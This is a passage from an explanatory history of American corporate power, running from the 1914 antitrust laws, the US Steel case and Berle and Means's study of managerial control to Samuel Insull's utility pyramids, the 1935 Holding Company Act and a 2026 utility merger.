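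Wilson's plan also needed a strong government. In a passage reprinted in *Woodrow Wilson on the New Freedom (1912)*, he wrote that there could be no fair play between individuals and trusts without the government's "resolute interference". His warning about capture therefore applies to his own prosecutors, because if the trusts controlled Washington, they could arrange for a lenient attorney general as easily as a lenient commission. But Roosevelt's commissioners would have had more to offer a company than a prosecutor does. A prosecutor may deal with a company once in ten years, whereas the commissioners would have approved its share issues and protected it from lawsuits for as long as it existed.

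Wilson won the election after Roosevelt and President William Howard Taft split the Republican vote, so the result does not show which plan the public preferred.

### The laws of 1914

Some members of Congress wanted to overturn the rule of reason by law. The Clayton Act left the rule in place and instead listed prohibited practices, as La Follette had proposed. It banned three practices where they might substantially lessen competition: charging different buyers different prices, selling goods on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's, and buying shares in a competing company. It did not cover buying a competitor's factories. The Act also restricted people from serving as directors of competing companies, but it would have let a man like Morgan sit on dozens of boards in unrelated businesses.

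The Federal Trade Commission Act took more from Roosevelt. It created a permanent commission of five members that could investigate companies, demand reports from them and order them to stop "unfair methods of competition", subject to review by the courts. But the commission could not limit a company's size, control share issues or protect a company from the Sherman Act in return for good behaviour. Wilson had accepted a commission after all, but its job was to police competition, and it lacked the powers that he thought would make companies want to control it.

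### The case against US Steel

The bankers J. P. Morgan & Company formed US Steel in 1901, as Brandeis (1913) recounted in *Other People's Money*. It united about 180 formerly independent businesses, and its capital of $1.4 billion was, as Reback notes, larger than the national debt. At its formation it made two-thirds of America's raw steel and 30 per cent of the world's, according to Warren's *Big Steel*. Its lawyers said it was meant to join every stage of production from the ore mine to the finished product. Reback studied how share prices moved when the merger was announced and concluded that its founders also expected power over steel prices.

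US Steel set those prices with its competitors. From 1907 Gary invited the heads of competing firms to dinners where they agreed to keep prices steady. The dinners stopped nine months before Taft's administration sued to dissolve the company in 1911. A judge in the lower court called them "pools without penalties". Wilson's administration continued the case, and the company won four to three in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920). Brandeis, by then a justice, took no part because he had earlier helped the prosecution.

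Justice Joseph McKenna wrote for the majority that the law "does not make mere size an offence". He accepted that the dinners may have been illegal, but found that US Steel had given them up because they did not work. He treated them as evidence that it had no monopoly, since a company that could dictate prices would not have needed to persuade its competitors. In his view, US Steel was stronger than any one competitor but no stronger than all of them together. He also noted that no competitor had complained and that 200 customers had testified in the company's favour.

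The government had already pointed out that it would be strange for U.S. Steel to escape liability because it had fixed prices with others' help. The competitors' silence is also poor evidence, since they made money when the biggest firm kept its prices up. Customers had less reason to be pleased with high prices. U.S. Steel had picked its 200 customer witnesses from about 40,000 customers, but McKenna could fairly answer that the government was free to call any of the others and called none.

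Justice William Day, who wrote the dissent, agreed that a company could lawfully be large and even dominate its industry if it had grown by lawful means. He thought US Steel had not, because its founders had combined competitors to end competition. They had also set aside $100 million in stock for the expenses of promoting the merger. Day would have dissolved the company, as the Court had dissolved Standard Oil. All seven justices who heard the case therefore accepted that size alone was lawful, and disagreed only about how US Steel had become so large.

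The case also gives some idea of how Roosevelt's kind of supervision could work. During the financial panic of 1907, US Steel bought a struggling competitor, the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company, after President Roosevelt approved the purchase. He later testified that nobody had deceived him and that the property had been nearly worthless in its owners' hands. McKenna wrote that Roosevelt's approval did not make the purchase legal but gave "assurance of its legality". Thirteen years later, Roosevelt's informal emergency decision had become part of the company's defence. This was the sort of closeness between government and business that worried Wilson.

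### Whether competition shrank US Steel

US Steel is a useful test of Brandeis's prediction because the judges found that it had competed fairly. It took no secret railway rebates and did not cut prices in one town to ruin a local competitor. If oversized firms need such methods to survive, US Steel should have declined.

US Steel's share of the market fell. The lower court found that it had 50.1 per cent of domestic business when it started and 40.9 per cent ten years later, counting finished products, where its share was smaller than in raw steel. McCraw and Reinhardt (1989), in *Losing to Win*, put its share of the American market at two-thirds in 1901 and one-third by the 1930s. They also cite a study of 34 dominant companies whose average share fell from 69 per cent in 1905 to 45 per cent in 1929, so US Steel's decline was fairly typical.

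It is less clear that inefficiency caused US Steel's loss of market share. A dominant firm can keep prices low to keep its competitors small, or it can charge more and take larger profits now while they grow. The second choice may be more profitable, even though the firm loses share. McCraw and Reinhardt find US Steel's decline consistent with this theory, though too few figures survive to test it properly. They give more weight to Gary's wish for stable prices, his fear of an antitrust suit and weaknesses in the company's organisation, the only one of the three that resembles what Brandeis had in mind.

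Gary deliberately let US Steel lose some of its market share. In 1911 he told government investigators that the heads of its subsidiaries had criticised him for building up their competitors, who undercut US Steel while it kept to its published prices. He also said that its share of tubes, wire and tin plate had been too large from the start, and that his policy was to let it fall. This weakens the reasoning of McKenna, who had treated the lost business as a sign that the company lacked power. It also suggests that the threat of a break-up restrained US Steel even though the government lost in court.

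Some evidence supports Brandeis. McCraw and Reinhardt note that British Steel, formed from 14 companies in 1967, saw its share of the home market fall from about 70 per cent to 48 per cent by 1980. Nippon Steel in Japan also lost share after its merger. Gary's preferences and American antitrust law cannot explain either case, so merged steel companies may have had a common difficulty.

It is hard to establish whether US Steel had grown too complicated for its managers. *Fortune* magazine wrote in 1936 that picturing the workings of the whole company was "extremely difficult, if not impossible." But that was the view of journalists, and the company's archives were still closed to independent scholars when McCraw and Reinhardt wrote.

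US Steel lost share without getting smaller, which is the larger problem for Brandeis. Its volume of business grew by 40.6 per cent in its first ten years, while eight competitors grew faster. Bethlehem Steel, one of the firms that later prospered at its expense, became a giant itself. Buyers of steel gained a choice of suppliers, but this did little for the independent proprietors whom Peckham and Brandeis wanted to protect. The big mills began to close only in the late 1970s, when demand shrank and imports rose, as Reutter (1988) describes in *The Rise and Decline of Big Steel*. A century after it was formed, US Steel made barely a tenth of the country's steel, according to The Frick Pittsburgh's description of *Big Steel*.

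## Shareholders without control: Berle and Means's study of 200 corporations, 1932

By about 1930 no shareholder on US Steel's books owned as much as 1 per cent of the company, and the twenty largest together held only 6.4 per cent. Working at Columbia University, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means set out to learn how common such dispersed ownership had become. Their book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), made famous the separation of ownership and control, in which shareholders own a company but managers decide what it does. It gave critics of bigness a new argument, that the managers of the largest companies no longer answered even to the owners.

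### How the study worked

According to Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, Means produced the statistics and also used them in his Harvard doctoral thesis. He first published the findings on control in an article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), which listed the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929: 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms. They had assets of $81.2 billion, about 47.7 per cent of the estimated assets of all non-financial corporations. Two years earlier the 200 largest had held 44 per cent.

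Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its managers and can dismiss them. Means therefore defined control as the actual power to choose a majority of the directors, and he sorted the companies by who held it.

| Who could choose the directors | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The existing managers, with no large shareholder | 44% | 58% |
| People with a small stake and a legal device that multiplied their votes | 21% | 22% |
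| Holders of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Holders of more than half the shares | 5% | 2% |
| A small group owning nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

The legal devices included chains of holding companies and shares without votes. A bank with less than $2.25 million in voting stock controlled the carmaker Dodge Brothers, which was worth $130 million.

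The percentages are less exact than they look. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspaper reports and Wall Street gossip for many of the others. He drew the line between minority control and management control at roughly 20 per cent of the stock, though no company in the management group had a known holding above 5 per cent. He also traced control up through corporate shareholders, so if a railroad controlled by its managers held a large minority stake in another railroad, he counted both as controlled by managers.

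*The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Non-Financial Corporations* (1940), a study by the SEC, the federal stock-market regulator, used better records and found that only 30 per cent of the companies had no dominant group of shareholders. One family or a few families controlled about 40 per cent, and other corporations controlled the remaining 30 per cent. The du Ponts, Mellons and Rockefellers alone controlled fifteen of the 200. This is a serious correction to Berle and Means's figure of 44 per cent, but the gap is partly due to the SEC counting companies controlled by other corporations separately, when managers may have run some of the parent companies. Later historians have also questioned how dispersed American shareholding was. Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank reviewed their work in 2009 and concluded that the pattern was mixed, but that the separation of ownership and control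 was still the right starting point for studying American companies.

### AT&T and its 650,000 owners

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) headed the Bell System, which controlled more than 80 per cent of the country's telephone business. *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), a Federal Communications Commission staff report, counted nearly 650,000 AT&T shareholders, up from about 7,000 in 1900. The company's directors together owned 11,742 of the 18.7 million shares, less than 0.1 per cent.

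The average AT&T shareholder had about 29 shares. If she wanted the president replaced, she could cast her 29 votes at the annual meeting, where they would make no difference. She could also stay at home, or sign the proxy form the company posted to her, which let a committee vote on her behalf. To win, she would have had to persuade hundreds of thousands of strangers to sign a different form. Postage alone, at three cents a letter, would have cost her nearly $20,000, while the managers, as Means pointed out, could charge the cost of defending themselves to the company. If better managers had then raised the dividend by a dollar a share, she would have gained $29 a year, and the other shareholders would have gained too without paying for the campaign.

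The committee didn't help her either. Until 1935 the president informally picked its members, almost always from among the directors. The company's secretary printed a ballot with the names of the existing directors, the president approved it, and the committee voted its own members and their colleagues back into office. From 1924 to 1935 it cast 55 to 73 per cent of all the votes in the company.

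Presidents also chose their successors. Theodore Vail picked Harry Thayer in 1919, and Thayer arranged for Walter Gifford to follow him in 1925. Thayer told a director that the organisation had "all of the elements of self-continuation". In 1923 he had a company clerk elected to the board to hold a seat for the son of George F. Baker, the banker who had helped direct the New Haven Railroad. Thayer asked the younger Baker to put "a share or two" in his own name so that he would qualify, and the board elected him three weeks later.

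Owning a lot of stock did not necessarily give a shareholder control. Clarence Mackay, who ran a rival telegraph system, was by far the largest shareholder in 1906, with more than 70,000 shares, but the directors refused his request for three seats on the board.

The Marxist writer Lewis Corey replied to Berle and Means in 1934 that managers were not independent but subordinate to a financial oligarchy. AT&T's history partly supports him. New York bankers helped install Vail in 1907 and had great influence over him for a decade. But the FCC found no direct evidence of outside pressure on the choice of directors after 1919, and described the management as autonomous, though respectful of certain banks.

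AT&T's case shows that its shareholders could not readily dismiss its managers, but not that they had good reason to. *Speech to celebrate the millionth stockholder of AT&T* gave the company's view that the owners trusted other people to run their property, and that this had produced a trusteeship larger than any before it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AT&T's managers ran the election that kept them in office, which ordinary trustees don't usually do.

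### The Florida chain-store tax

Brandeis, by then on the Supreme Court, used the book within months of its publication, in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). Chain stores had spread quickly in the 1920s, and many states taxed them to protect independent shopkeepers. In this case, a group of chains challenged a 1931 Florida law that charged an annual licence fee for every shop. The fee per shop rose with the number of shops an owner had, and rose again if they were in more than one county. An owner with fourteen shops in one county paid $10 for each, or $140 in total. Opening a fifteenth in the same county raised the total to $150, but opening it in another county raised the fee for all fifteen to $15 each and the total to $225.

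The majority let states tax chains more heavily than single shops, as the Court had done two years earlier, but struck down Florida's extra charge on chains with shops in more than one county. Justice Owen Roberts could find no reason for the charge. He rejected the suggestion that Florida was aiming at giant corporations, because a local owner with one shop on each side of a county line paid the higher rate, while a national chain with several shops in one county did not.

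Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, would have upheld the whole tax. He argued that incorporation is a privilege granted by the state, so the state may also discourage companies from growing too large. For much of the nineteenth century, states had done so directly. They let companies incorporate only for certain purposes, often for no more than 20, 30 or 50 years. They also limited how much capital a company could raise and how much it could borrow, and banned it from owning stock in other companies.

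In his account, the states gave up these limits because companies could escape them, not because legislators had come to think them wrong. Small states wanted incorporation fees, so they offered and advertised easier terms. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. New York removed its ceiling on capital in 1890, after companies began leaving for New Jersey. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone there. By 1904 the seven largest trusts were all New Jersey corporations.

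Brandeis then turned to Berle and Means's findings that the 200 largest companies controlled about a quarter of the national wealth and that a few hundred people dominated them. Five of the chains suing Florida were among the 200, and together they had 19,718 shops. He called the giant corporation the "Frankenstein monster" that states had created through their corporation laws, because he thought such companies could sometimes dominate the state itself.

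Brandeis's history is persuasive about how the limits disappeared, and it complicates the comparison. New York lost control of its corporations because they could incorporate in New Jersey instead, and medium-sized companies could have done the same. A federal incorporation law could have ended the competition between states without breaking up any firms. Roberts also had the stronger argument about the county line. Brandeis may have been right that Floridians wanted to save their independent shopkeepers, but a fee that fell on a grocer with two shops was a clumsy way to do it.

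### Why Berle did not want to break up the corporations

Berle grew up admiring Brandeis and started his career at Brandeis's old law firm. Wang, in *Neo-Brandeisianism and the New Deal*, finds much of Brandeis in Berle's attack on financiers who used other people's money. But Berle thought that large organisations would last, and the book's preface accused Brandeis of wanting to "turn the clock backward". Brandeis wanted people to take part in running businesses, whereas Berle expected investors to remain passive and wanted the law to protect them.

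Berle first proposed that courts should treat managers' powers as held in trust for the shareholders, so that managers could not use those powers to enrich themselves. He admitted that this would take an unusually expert and brave court. He also saw a difficulty in the proposal, because owners are usually given the profits for both taking risks and running the business, and these shareholders only took risks. They needed a return large enough to keep them investing, and he saw no economic reason to pay them more.

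Berle and Means ended the book by proposing that the managers of great corporations become a neutral body of experts who balanced the claims of different groups. They argued that the great corporation had come to rival the state and might even replace it as the main form of social organisation, in a passage Tsuk quotes in *From Pluralism to Individualism*. The Texas Observer (1993) compares the proposal to the ideas of Herbert Croly, the journalist who had defended large firms before the 1912 election, because it would have turned private companies into something close to public utilities.

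Berle's plan was weak on the question of who would judge the managers. A manager who answers only to shareholders has one measure of success, but one who must also consider workers, customers and the town can defend almost any decision by saying that it helped one of them. The plan needed some outside body with the power to overrule managers, and the book gave little detail about what that body would be.

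Congress passed more modest measures. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose facts about new shares, and a 1934 law created the SEC. In 1935 the SEC required companies to state on their proxy forms whether the management was asking for the votes. AT&T complied by having its board formally choose the proxy committee. The following year, it stated openly on the form that the committee would vote for the existing directors. Shareholders now knew more about the election but had no more choice in it than before.

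### Galbraith: power passes to the specialists

Means had noticed that dispersed ownership meant a company's size was no longer limited by the wealth of one family. He thought the only limit left was the ability of a few people to run such a large organisation, which was the limit Brandeis had relied on.

John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist, argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that companies had found a way round this limit too. He thought power had passed from the managers at the top to groups of specialists lower down, whom he called the technostructure. When a carmaker is deciding whether to build a new engine, one engineer knows whether the metal will stand the heat, another knows what the casting will cost, and someone in marketing knows what drivers will pay. Nobody knows all of this, so they have to work out a plan together. The chief executive cannot check the plan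 without repeating their work, and if he rejects it, he is replacing their knowledge with a guess, so he usually approves it.

This answers part of Brandeis's argument that the important questions must all reach the same few people. If groups can settle those questions before they reach the head of a company, the company can grow well beyond what he understands. But he then loses some control, even if every layer of management passes down his orders unchanged.

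Galbraith probably overstated the power of specialists. A chief executive who can't design an engine can still decide whether to spend money on engines or trucks. He can also replace the head of the engine group if the last two engines failed, or ask a second group to examine the first group's plan. Galbraith supported his claim mainly by describing how such decisions must work, and he had nothing like Means's count of 200 companies to show how often specialists prevailed. He also expected large firms to be fairly safe from the market, but the American steel and car companies of the 1970s were not.

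### Whether companies without owners do worse

Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, who had refused to resign, after a public fight for proxies. Rockefeller won 59 per cent of all the votes while holding only 14.5 per cent of the stock. In the same year, shareholders voted out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had allegedly tried to make customers vegetarian. But Rockefeller had a famous name and could pay for the best lawyers, and Means doubted that many others could have won with so small a stake.

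The legal scholar Henry Manne offered a more general answer in 1965. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls. Someone can then buy a majority of the shares cheaply, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. The woman with 29 AT&T shares would not need to organise anybody, because she would only have to accept a good offer. Means had thought it practically impossible for anyone to buy a majority of General Motors, but by the 1980s buyers could borrow enough to take over some very large companies. Managers limited the threat of takeover with defences such as the poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if an unwelcome bidder acquires too much. Many states also passed laws to protect local companies from takeover.

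A second answer relies on pay. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that investors expect managers to waste some of their money, so they pay less for the shares. A founder who wants a good price therefore has a reason to accept audits and a contract that ties his pay to results. This works well for a founder selling shares in his own firm, but less well for someone like Gifford, who rose through a company that had sold its shares long before. The SEC reported in 1940 that half the officers and directors of the 200 companies each held less than $20,000 of their own company's securities, at market prices of September 1939. In 1990 Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that a typical chief executive gained only about $3.25 for every $1,000 he added to the value of his company. Companies then granted far more stock options, which strengthened the link but also rewarded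 executives who raised the share price by misstating the accounts.

If separating ownership from control did serious damage, companies run by managers should earn less than companies with a dominant owner. In 1983 George Stigler and Claire Friedland examined data from Berle and Means's period and found no clear difference in profits or executives' pay. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn compared 511 large companies in 1985 and found no relation between profits and how concentrated the ownership was. These results are evidence against the idea that dispersed ownership is generally ruinous, but weaker evidence that it is harmless, because investors may keep large stakes in the companies where managers most need watching. The two kinds of company could then earn the same profits even if a dominant owner made a great difference to some of them.

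Profits also have little to do with Brandeis's complaint in the Florida case. A chain store whose managers served their shareholders perfectly would still put independent grocers out of business, and might do so faster than one whose managers did not.

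## Samuel Insull's electricity companies and the Holding Company Act of 1935

In the 1920s, promoters used chains of holding companies to take control of local electricity and gas companies across the United States. The best known was Samuel Insull of Chicago, whose group collapsed in 1932. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to simplify such groups and break up the most scattered ones. Antitrust law had dealt with monopoly and unfair conduct, but the 1935 Act treated a needlessly complicated corporate structure as a harm in itself, which very few laws have done.

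### How Insull made electricity cheap

Insull left London in 1881, aged 21, to become Thomas Edison's private secretary. At 33 he took over a small power company in Chicago and bought out its competitors until he had a monopoly on the city's electric lighting. Allen writes in *Lords of Creation*, a 1935 history of American finance, that Insull knew the business in every detail and understood, unlike many of his rivals, that rates should fall as people used more power.

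Most of the cost of electricity is in the plant and the wires. If a power station costs $1 million a year to own and staff and sells 10 million kilowatt-hours, it has to charge ten cents for each one to cover that cost. If it sells 40 million, it can charge two and a half cents. A second company on the same streets would duplicate the wires and divide the customers. Insull therefore wanted a monopoly, low rates to attract customers and the largest generators he could buy. When his directors hesitated over a new kind of steam turbine, he personally guaranteed the cost, according to American Heritage's *The Fall of Samuel Insull*. Americans' use of electricity grew from 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 118 billion in 1929.

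Insull began buying power companies outside the Chicago area in 1905, and in 1912 he formed a holding company, Middle West Utilities, to raise money to buy more. It could save a small-town power company money by lending it engineers, buying equipment in bulk and borrowing on better terms. By 1932 Middle West served 6 million people in 5,321 cities and towns, Time reported. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article* recalls a 1931 magazine debate in which Insull's brother Martin argued against regulating holding companies, pointing to the modest size of the average electricity bill. This was a good defence of the power stations but hardly addressed the layers of companies above them.

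### A pyramid in numbers

An electricity company might have $256 million of capital, three-quarters of it in bonds and preferred stock, which pay a fixed return and carry no votes. The other $64 million is common stock, which carries the votes and receives whatever profit is left. A promoter who doesn't have $64 million can form a holding company to buy the common stock, and raise three-quarters of the price by selling the holding company's own bonds and preferred stock to the public. He then needs only $16 million to control both companies, and he can reduce that sum by putting another holding company on top.

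| Company | Its capital | Common stock that controls it | Owner of that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $256 million | $64 million | First holding company |
| First holding company | $64 million | $16 million | Second holding company |
| Second holding company | $16 million | $4 million | Third holding company |
| Third holding company | $4 million | $1 million | The promoter |

The promoter now controls $256 million of capital with $1 million, or about 0.4 per cent. Another layer would cut the sum he needs to $250,000. Healy (1939), an SEC commissioner, said in a speech at Harvard on the industry's finances that some real groups had as many as eight holding companies between the power station and the top company.

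The layers multiply profits and losses as well as control. If the bonds and preferred stock pay 6 per cent at every level, and the operating company earns 7 per cent on its capital, it earns $17.9 million. It pays $11.5 million on its bonds and preferred stock and passes the other $6.4 million up to the first holding company, a 10 per cent return on the operating company's common stock. After each holding company makes its fixed payments, the return on common stock is 22 per cent in the first, 70 per cent in the second and 262 per cent in the third, where the promoter makes $2.6 million a year on his $1 million.

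If the operating company's earnings fall to 5.5 per cent, it passes only $2.6 million to the first holding company, which owes $2.9 million. The first holding company cannot meet its payments, and the two above it receive nothing. The operating company still pays all its creditors, and its customers would notice no difference.

Insull's chains of ownership were longer and less regular than this. Four companies stood between Androscoggin Electric, a small business in Maine, and Middle West Utilities, which was itself below the top of the group.

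### Accounts, fees and regulators

Each layer gave the group another chance to create profits on paper. In January 1928 Middle West sold some securities to National Electric Power, a company it controlled, for over $3 million more than it had paid for them. Under the same agreement, National Electric Power sold Middle West other securities, also at a gain of more than $3 million. Both companies recorded a profit, although no money came in from outside. Middle West recorded both gains, about $6 million, because it had a claim on National Electric Power's profits.

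Companies also raised the value of their property on their books, a practice known as a write-up. The Federal Trade Commission examined 91 operating companies and found that write-ups made up $599 million of the $3.3 billion in assets they listed, more than a sixth. Healy described one group that relied on an apparently independent engineer to value its property. Bank records showed that the engineer paid his fees into an account he could not draw on, because the money belonged to one of the men who controlled the group.

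Holding companies could also take money out of the operating companies through management fees, and regulators could not judge whether those fees were fair. State commissions set electricity rates to cover a company's costs and a fair return. Management fees counted as a cost, so customers paid them. Between 1925 and 1930, one Insull service company charged operating companies $4.1 million for work that cost it $2.1 million. A state commission could see the fee but had no right to inspect the service company's books, because that company sold no electricity. A group with only two layers of companies could have used the same gap in the law, so the problem was more a lack of legal access than a lack of understanding.

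Access to the books might not have been enough in Illinois, where, according to Allen, Insull gave cash contributions to the chairman of the state commission that ruled on his rates. Woodrow Wilson had warned in 1912 that regulated companies would try to gain this kind of influence over their regulators. Earlier in his career Insull had welcomed regulation, saying that an official with the right to look into his affairs could tell him if anything was wrong.

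### The collapse of 1932

Insull controlled much of his group through minority holdings, and by 1928 he feared that someone would buy enough stock to take part of it from him. To keep control, he formed two more holding companies, Insull Utility Investments in 1928 and Corporation Securities late in 1929. His family received common stock in Insull Utility Investments at $7.54 a share. The shares sold for $30 when they began trading in January 1929 and reached $149 one day that August.

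After the stock market crashed in the autumn of 1929, Insull kept paying dividends and kept buying his own companies' shares to hold up the price. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had built up a large block of Insull stock, is said to have threatened to sell it all on the open market unless Insull bought him out at a high price. Insull bought him out. He and his associates borrowed heavily and put up stock as security, and as the stock's price fell, the banks demanded more security. In April 1932 Owen D. Young, the chairman of General Electric, and a group of New York bankers told Insull that his position was hopeless.

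The collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to *From Insull to Enron* (2005), an article in an energy law journal. Insull had pledged most of the top companies' assets to the banks, so little remained for anyone else. O'Brien, who ran the SEC's public utilities division, reported in *Some Current Problems under the Public Utility Holding Company Act* (1941) that holders of Insull Utility Investments' unsecured bonds eventually got back $83.47 of every $1,000.

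Insull fled to Greece, but the authorities eventually brought him back, and three juries acquitted him. The first reached its verdict in five minutes. One juror, a former sheriff, said that the crooks he knew kept no books, falsified them or destroyed them, whereas the government had built its case on Insull's own records. Insull's record-keeping compares well with that of the New Haven Railroad's managers.

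### Whether anyone understood the group

Young gave the best-known testimony that nobody understood the structure of Insull's companies. Allen quotes him as saying that it was impossible for any man to grasp, and that any accounting system for it would mislead "even the officers themselves". Young believed that even Insull could no longer understand the connections between the companies.

Young's ignorance of the companies came partly from their structure, but also from his own lack of curiosity. When a lawyer for the bondholders questioned him in Manhattan, he said that he had bought stock when Insull formed his new holding companies in 1929. He had never looked at the balance sheets, he said, because he could not have sold the stock without offending Insull. Time, reporting on the session, added that General Electric had lent Insull $2 million in December 1931 without asking what it was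 for. Insull was a large customer, and Young thought it natural to help him.

The strangest feature of the group was that its two top companies owned parts of each other. At one time Corporation Securities held 28.9 per cent of Insull Utility Investments, which in turn held 12.5 per cent of Corporation Securities, so neither could be valued without the other. This is confusing, but it is only a problem in algebra. If Corporation Securities has $50 million of other assets, Insull Utility Investments has $100 million and neither has any debt, their values C and I satisfy two equations:

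C = 50 + 0.289 × I

I = 100 + 0.125 × C

Corporation Securities works out to be worth about $82 million and Insull Utility Investments about $110 million, for an apparent total of $192 million. Their assets other than their holdings in each other come to only $150 million, so adding up the two balance sheets would count $42 million twice.

Finding the right figures for such equations was much harder. The two companies' other assets were mostly shares in companies further down, some of which had marked up their property or booked profits on sales to each other. At Insull's trial, the federal prosecutor wrote two equations on a blackboard to show what Corporation Securities stock was worth, and Allen reports that they bewildered the jury.

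Other groups were as confusing. The Associated Gas and Electric group contained two companies called Rochester Central Power Corporation, one in New York and one in Delaware. Investors in its main company could choose from at least twenty kinds of security in 1929. Allen thought the confusion sometimes looked deliberate. Healy, who dealt with these groups at the SEC, said that some structures had been "beyond the comprehension of the layman and in certain instances the expert".

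There is less evidence about how well Insull himself understood his companies. According to The Harvard Crimson, a Chicago banker complained in 1934 that no one else knew enough about the Insull properties to run them without Insull's help. This suggests that Insull understood the power companies, but he may still have lost track of their finances.

### Complexity or debt

A simpler explanation for Insull's ruin is that he borrowed too much before a depression. After his questioning in Manhattan, Young told reporters that Insull's steps had been "sound at every point" if one assumed that the Depression was temporary or that Insull's operating companies' stocks were worth much more than the market price. At his trial, as quoted in Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*, Insull called his total reliance on Chicago banks "one of my great mistakes" and said that closer relations with banks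 in New York, Boston and Philadelphia might have saved him in 1932.

A comparison with other groups supports this view. Allen notes that some pyramids built much like Insull's survived the Depression. O'Brien writes that groups with less debt also suffered, but that they missed dividends on their preferred stock, while the top Insull companies went bankrupt. If groups with similar structures but different debts had different fates, debt probably brought Insull down.

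But the layers were also a way to borrow, since each new holding company sold more bonds and preferred stock against the same power stations. The layered companies' accounts made further borrowing easier too. One investigator, N. R. Danielian, estimated that under strict accounting Middle West would have reported losses for most of its existence. Investors who had seen those losses might have stopped lending years earlier. The complexity let Insull run up far more debt before anyone stopped him, though it probably did not cause the collapse.

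### Section 11

In March 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the government could not effectively regulate holding companies that had become "private empires within the nation". The industry accepted that the abuses required federal regulation but wanted to keep the groups intact, while Congress decided to reorganise them.

Section 11 of the 1935 Act gave the SEC the unusual duty of examining the structure of every registered holding company and determining how far "unnecessary complexities" could be removed. The SEC explained in October 1935 that the disclosure law of 1933 did not let it block a share issue on the grounds that the issue would make a utility's finances worse.

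One part of the section dealt with geography. It limited each holding company to a single integrated system, meaning plants and lines that could work together economically in one area. The company could keep another system only if it met three conditions:

- The additional system would lose substantial economies if it became independent.
- All the additional systems lay in one state, in adjoining states or in a neighbouring foreign country.
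- The combined group was not so large that it impaired local management, efficient operation or effective regulation.

The last condition limited size in a way the Sherman Act never had. A company that had not fixed prices or cheated investors could still lose part of its business only because it had become too large for regulators to deal with.

The other part dealt with structure. It allowed no more than three layers, including the operating company. In the example above, this would eliminate the third holding company, so the promoter would need $4 million instead of $1 million to keep control. The SEC also had to remove any company that "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated the group, and to correct unfair distributions of votes. It was sensible to combine a fixed limit with the SEC's judgement. The limit was easy to check, but a promoter could still build a very confusing group with only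 three layers. Other sections of the Act blocked Insull's methods more directly, for example by making companies provide services within a group at cost.

### Twenty-six years of enforcement

The industry fought section 11 harder than anything else in the bill. Opponents called the section the "death sentence", and the utility executive Wendell Willkie claimed credit for the name, according to HistoryNet. The Act that Roosevelt signed on 26 August 1935 ran to 297 pages. Time reported that shortly before the final vote, the Speaker of the House admitted that he did not know enough about the bill to discuss its merits.

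Holding companies then challenged the Act in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold even the duty to register with the SEC until 1938. A year later Healy found that many groups were voluntarily removing unneeded companies but had made little progress on voting rights or unpaid dividends. In one group, the common stock controlled everything, but together with surplus it made up 0.9 per cent of the group's $461 million of capital. After subtracting the dividends owed to preferred shareholders, that amount was negative.

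By the autumn of 1941, O'Brien could list seven operating companies in which holding companies had successfully sold their shares. One was San Diego Gas & Electric, which belonged to the heavily indebted holding company Standard Gas and Electric. Standard offered its bondholders San Diego shares in exchange for their bonds, then sold the remaining shares to the public. Standard reduced its debt, and investors received a direct stake in a profitable business.

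Such sales were practical because an operating company had its own plant and customers and could carry on without its parent. This is much less true of the parts of a large bank. O'Brien also noticed that the industry's leaders had become more willing to comply, and thought this was partly because they needed money. Demand for electricity was rising with the defence programme, new power stations required capital, and few people would buy shares in a company years behind on its dividends. Some groups might therefore have simplified themselves eventually without the Act.

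The appeals lasted eleven years, and Electric Bond and Share, the biggest group of the 1920s, did not finish breaking up until 1961, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The remedy was slow, but it suited the problem because it removed the holding companies that state regulators could not reach and left the local monopolies and their large power stations alone. Customers could therefore keep the savings that Insull had shown were possible.

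### Repeal and the NextEra–Dominion merger

Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Utilities can now propose combinations that section 11 would have made very difficult, and the largest of these is before regulators. In May 2026 NextEra Energy, which owns Florida's biggest electricity company, agreed to buy Dominion Energy, which serves Virginia and the Carolinas, for about $67 billion in stock. Together they would have about 10 million customer accounts. Florida does not border any of Dominion's three states, so under the 1935 Act the companies would probably have had to prove that they formed a single integrated system.

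NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, makes much the same case for size as Insull did. In WUWF's *Florida's NextEra moves to acquire Dominion Energy* (2026), he says the company wants scale because it brings "capital and operating efficiencies", as data centres push up demand for power. But when the companies had to support this claim at hearings in Virginia, their witnesses could not say how much buying equipment in bulk would save, according to Heckt's *Dominion-NextEra merger hearings wrap up at the SCC*.

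WVTF's *Dominion Energy to merge with Florida company, creating a utility titan* (2026) quotes David Pomerantz, who runs the watchdog group Energy and Policy Institute, as saying that the combined company would be "nearly impossible to regulate". He cited the company's money and political influence and did not mention the complexity of its structure. Insull's payments in Illinois show why this worries people, though a much smaller utility can also buy influence in one state.

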